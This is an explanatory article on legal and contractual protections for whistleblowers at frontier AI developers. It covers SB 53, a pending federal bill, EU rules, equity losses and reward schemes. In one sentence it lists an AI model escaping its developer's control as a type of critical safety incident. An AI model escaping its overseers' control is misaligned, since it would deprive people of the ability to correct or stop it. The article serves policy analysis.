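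These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Jacob Hilton gave the example of an OpenAI team without enough time for promised safety work, which may have broken no law in 2024. Breaking such a promise now violates California law if the promise is in the published framework, and LawAI concludes that any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened may report it to the authorities.

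If a danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition quite narrow. LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, though a court may have to decide. The definition almost certainly excludes a recruiter who overhears something alarming, as well as contractors, whom developers often use to test their models.

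The danger must also meet a threshold, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only some kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who finds a flaw can't easily know whether it could cause that much harm.

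SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and other covered employees who can investigate the problem, but not to journalists or outside safety groups such as METR. The section bars developers from using a contract to prevent the covered reports, but not from using one to prevent public criticism. If OpenAI brought back its old exit agreement, the law would let a safety researcher who had signed it go to the attorney general but would not help her to publish an article.

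One clause of SB 53 does mention equity. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*, a loss in the value of equity "does not count as damage to or loss of property" under the chapter. This is most naturally read as a limit on what counts towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Without it, a 2.8% fall in OpenAI's value, about $35 billion, would count as 35 times that threshold. The clause does not rule out a claim for equity an employee loses when the company dismisses her, though she might read it that way, and nothing in the whistleblower section guarantees such a claim.

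SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for a temporary court order against the retaliation, and the judge must consider how the case might frighten her colleagues.

For someone with a lot of unvested equity, that order could be the most valuable part of the law. If her $3 million vests evenly over two years, each month that a court keeps her in her job is worth $125,000 in equity, before any change in the share price. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, about the amount that vests in two and a half days.

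SB 53, California's frontier safety law, may not last in its current form. The House is considering a package that would override state laws on how developers build AI models, initially for three years. One sponsor's office said the package would make SB 53 a federal matter (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the whistleblower section would survive, since it is part of the state's labour code.

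### The federal bill and the question of equity

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Its prospects after that are reasonable, because three of the six original sponsors are Democrats and Democrats will control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

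The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people than SB 53 does, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties. An employee could report a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, the sort of weakness William Saunders described to a Senate subcommittee in 2024. An employee could also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the quoted words because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any action as an appropriate response.

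Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Courts have sometimes compensated people for lost stock options but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that options are not wages.

The difference is very large for AI staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with a salary of $278,500 loses $3 million in unvested equity and wins her case after two years without work:

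| | Her loss | Double back pay without equity | Double back pay with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $557,000 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Unvested equity | $3 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Total | about $3.6 million | $1.1 million | $7.1 million |

If the award excludes equity, she recovers less than a third of what she lost, unless the court makes up the rest through other damages. Even an award that included equity would depend heavily on the date at which the court valued the shares, since Anthropic's more than tripled in value in 2026.

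Access to share sales may be better protected than unvested equity. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". If OpenAI kept a former employee out of a tender offer because she had gone to Congress, she could argue that this wording covers her case. OpenAI would presumably answer that access to tender offers was never one of those terms.

Proving why a company dismissed someone would still be hard. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying a California rule under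 which a court presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The company would then have to produce its evidence, though the rule would not settle who was telling the truth.

The bill would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo only in part. By refusing to sign a contract, he risked vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, whereas the bill protects people who report something to the authorities or their managers. Because nobody can waive their rights under the bill, he could have signed and kept his right to talk to Congress, but the contract's promise never to criticise OpenAI in public would still have bound him.

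The bill also has gaps. It would probably not protect a researcher at an outside testing group who discovers that a developer has misreported her results, because she is not the developer's employee or contractor. A foreign engineer who works for the developer would have the same remedies as other employees, but Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not address immigration status. If her visa depends on her job, she may have to leave the country before she can win her case, and she might fear that more than losing her equity.

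### When European law allows someone to go public

Under the EU directive, an employee can go public if she has already reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to them might expose her to retaliation. The directive also protects her if she had to reveal a trade secret to expose the breach.

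This answers a question that the Right to Warn letter left open. If a company plans to release a dangerous model in ten days, a European employee may not have to wait for a reply. She needs a breach of EU law to report, but a skipped test may well qualify, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and to report serious incidents. She can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, through what Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first channel for AI whistleblowers.

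The directive requires full compensation for retaliation but leaves the details to each country. A national court, such as Ireland's, would have to decide whether that includes unvested shares in an American company. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin can use these rights, but one in San Francisco, where far more of the important decisions are made, probably can't.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Google's code of conduct also forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the law or the company's rules. These promises are worth having, but they leave each company to investigate itself, and neither policy gives employees a right to their unvested equity.

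SB 53 gives the hotlines of large developers some legal backing. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation to an employee who reports anonymously, and must tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, except those the report accuses. LawAI explains that an employee may use the hotline if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the hotline properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliated.

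Anthropic's non-disparagement clauses were milder than OpenAI's. In a July 2024 comment on LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity. It had included them in some severance agreements, which offered departing employees extra money in return for accepting conditions. Employees could therefore refuse to sign and keep everything they had earned. Some of the agreements had not made clear that employees could tell people they had signed, but McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so.

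His promise not to enforce the old clauses applied to people who wanted to raise safety concerns and left out other criticism. A former employee who wanted to speak out against the company's political donations, for example, could not be sure that the promise covered her.

In October 2024 Anthropic made a more formal commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to keep the existence of such terms secret. A company can change such a policy without asking its staff, but if it put the same promise in the framework that SB 53 requires, breaking the promise would apparently violate state law.

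### The four requests, two and a half years later

Measured against what the Right to Warn letter asked for, the record is uneven:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested benefits | Partly met: it dropped most bans but kept mutual ones, and it still decides who may sell | Partly met: its pledge covers safety concerns | Partly met: staff can sell vested shares freely, but there is no known pledge on criticism | Partly met: SB 53 voids contracts that block reports to authorities |
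| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met: internal hotline | Partly met: internal channel | Partly met: internal channel | Partly met: separate internal and official channels |
| Freedom to criticise openly while protecting trade secrets | Disputed since the dismissals of October 2026 | Partly met: staff have agreed with critics in public | Unclear: one employee signed the letter by name | Unmet in the United States, partly met in the EU |
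| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other channels fail | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet in the United States, partly met in the EU |

The companies have done the most on the request that required the smallest concession. OpenAI gave up very little when it dropped a clause that had become a public embarrassment and might not have been enforceable. Letting staff publish internal documents would be a much bigger concession, and none of the three companies has agreed to it.

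Gitau and colleagues want Congress to allow public disclosure under conditions similar to Europe's, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States. But the European rule would be a reasonable model, because it requires most people to report to the authorities first and lets them go public if the authorities do nothing.

### Changing how staff can sell and vest

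Developers could remove some of the pressure by changing their equity contracts. The simplest change is to give staff the right to take part in every tender offer on the same terms as anyone else who has held their shares as long. OpenAI's staff would benefit most, since Anthropic's will be able to sell on the stock exchange. In the earlier example, being kept out of tenders for five years cost the holder of $4 million in vested equity about $1.3 million. This right would prevent that loss. It wouldn't protect staff from a fall in the share price, except that those who had sold more shares would have fewer left to lose money on.

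The main drawback is that OpenAI would still decide whether to hold a tender. It could also cut everyone's allocation if many people wanted to sell. Unless the contract fixed the employee's share of each sale, the company could honour her right to take part while letting her sell only a few shares.

A company could also let an independent person, such as a retired judge, whom it could not dismiss for an unwelcome decision, settle disputes about who is eligible to sell in a tender offer. This too would reduce only the losses that the company imposes. The process might be too slow, because a tender offer may stay open for just a few weeks and an inquiry into why the company excluded someone could take months. The company could let the excluded person sell at once, with the money held until the decision. If she lost, she would get her shares back and the buyer would get its cash back, though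 buyers might dislike the uncertainty.

Neither change protects unvested equity, which is what most current employees risk losing. A contract could let equity keep vesting if the company dismisses someone for raising a safety concern. If the engineer in the example could rely on this completely, dismissal would cost her none of her $3 million. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the law might go further and make the equity vest immediately, which they think would be a strong incentive to report violations.

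Deciding what counts as retaliation is difficult. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about the reasons for the dismissals, and a clause about vesting would have sent that dispute to an arbitrator without clarifying the facts. Such a clause would also give an employee who expected to lose her job for poor work a reason to file a safety report first. A company could also punish someone less visibly by keeping her on and giving her no new equity. In a fast-growing company, that might cost her a great deal over several years, and the retaliation would be very hard to prove.

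Even so, this is the most useful of the three changes because it deals with the largest loss. It would be better still if the company had to prove it had another reason for the dismissal, as SB 53 already requires in court.

### What a reward would have to pay

A reward can make up for either kind of loss because it is money. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting fine, perhaps the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. They found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases and damage to the whistleblower's career in 43–57%. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so people who reported quietly and kept their jobs are probably missing.

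At least 87% of these whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and money played some part in only 27% of cases, although rewards were seldom available. A reward might therefore matter less as a temptation than as insurance for someone who already wants to speak but fears the consequences.

To replace $3 million in unvested equity, the fine would have to be large:

| When and how likely the reward is | Fine needed if she gets 30% | Fine needed if she gets 10% |
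|---|---|---|
| Certain, and paid at once | $10 million | $30 million |
| Certain, but paid after five years | $15 million | $44 million |
| A one in four chance, paid after five years | $59 million | $176 million |

The last two rows use the 8% annual return assumed earlier. Five years is a realistic wait, since the rewards for exposing healthcare fraud took five to ten. Taxes and legal fees would raise the figures. The figures would be lower if she thought she might keep her job, or if a rival company replaced part of her grant.

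Fines for breaking AI safety rules are much smaller than these amounts. SB 53 caps the fine for a violation other than retaliation at $1 million, so even a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. That would cover the $196,000 she might lose from a 2.8% fall in the share price, but it is only a tenth of her unvested equity. California would have to raise its fines a great deal, or fund rewards from another source, before a reward could cover what she would lose if she were dismissed.

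The federal bill offers no reward. For now, an AI employee may receive one only if the failure also amounts to securities fraud, or if the company has defrauded the government, for example by lying about the safety of a model it sold to a federal agency. In the latter case, the False Claims Act entitles the employee to a share of the money recovered.

Tying rewards to fines may also mean that an employee who finds a problem early earns more by waiting, because the fine will usually be larger if the violation has gone on longer or done more damage. A regulator could counter this by paying a higher percentage for early reports. It would be harder to reward someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.
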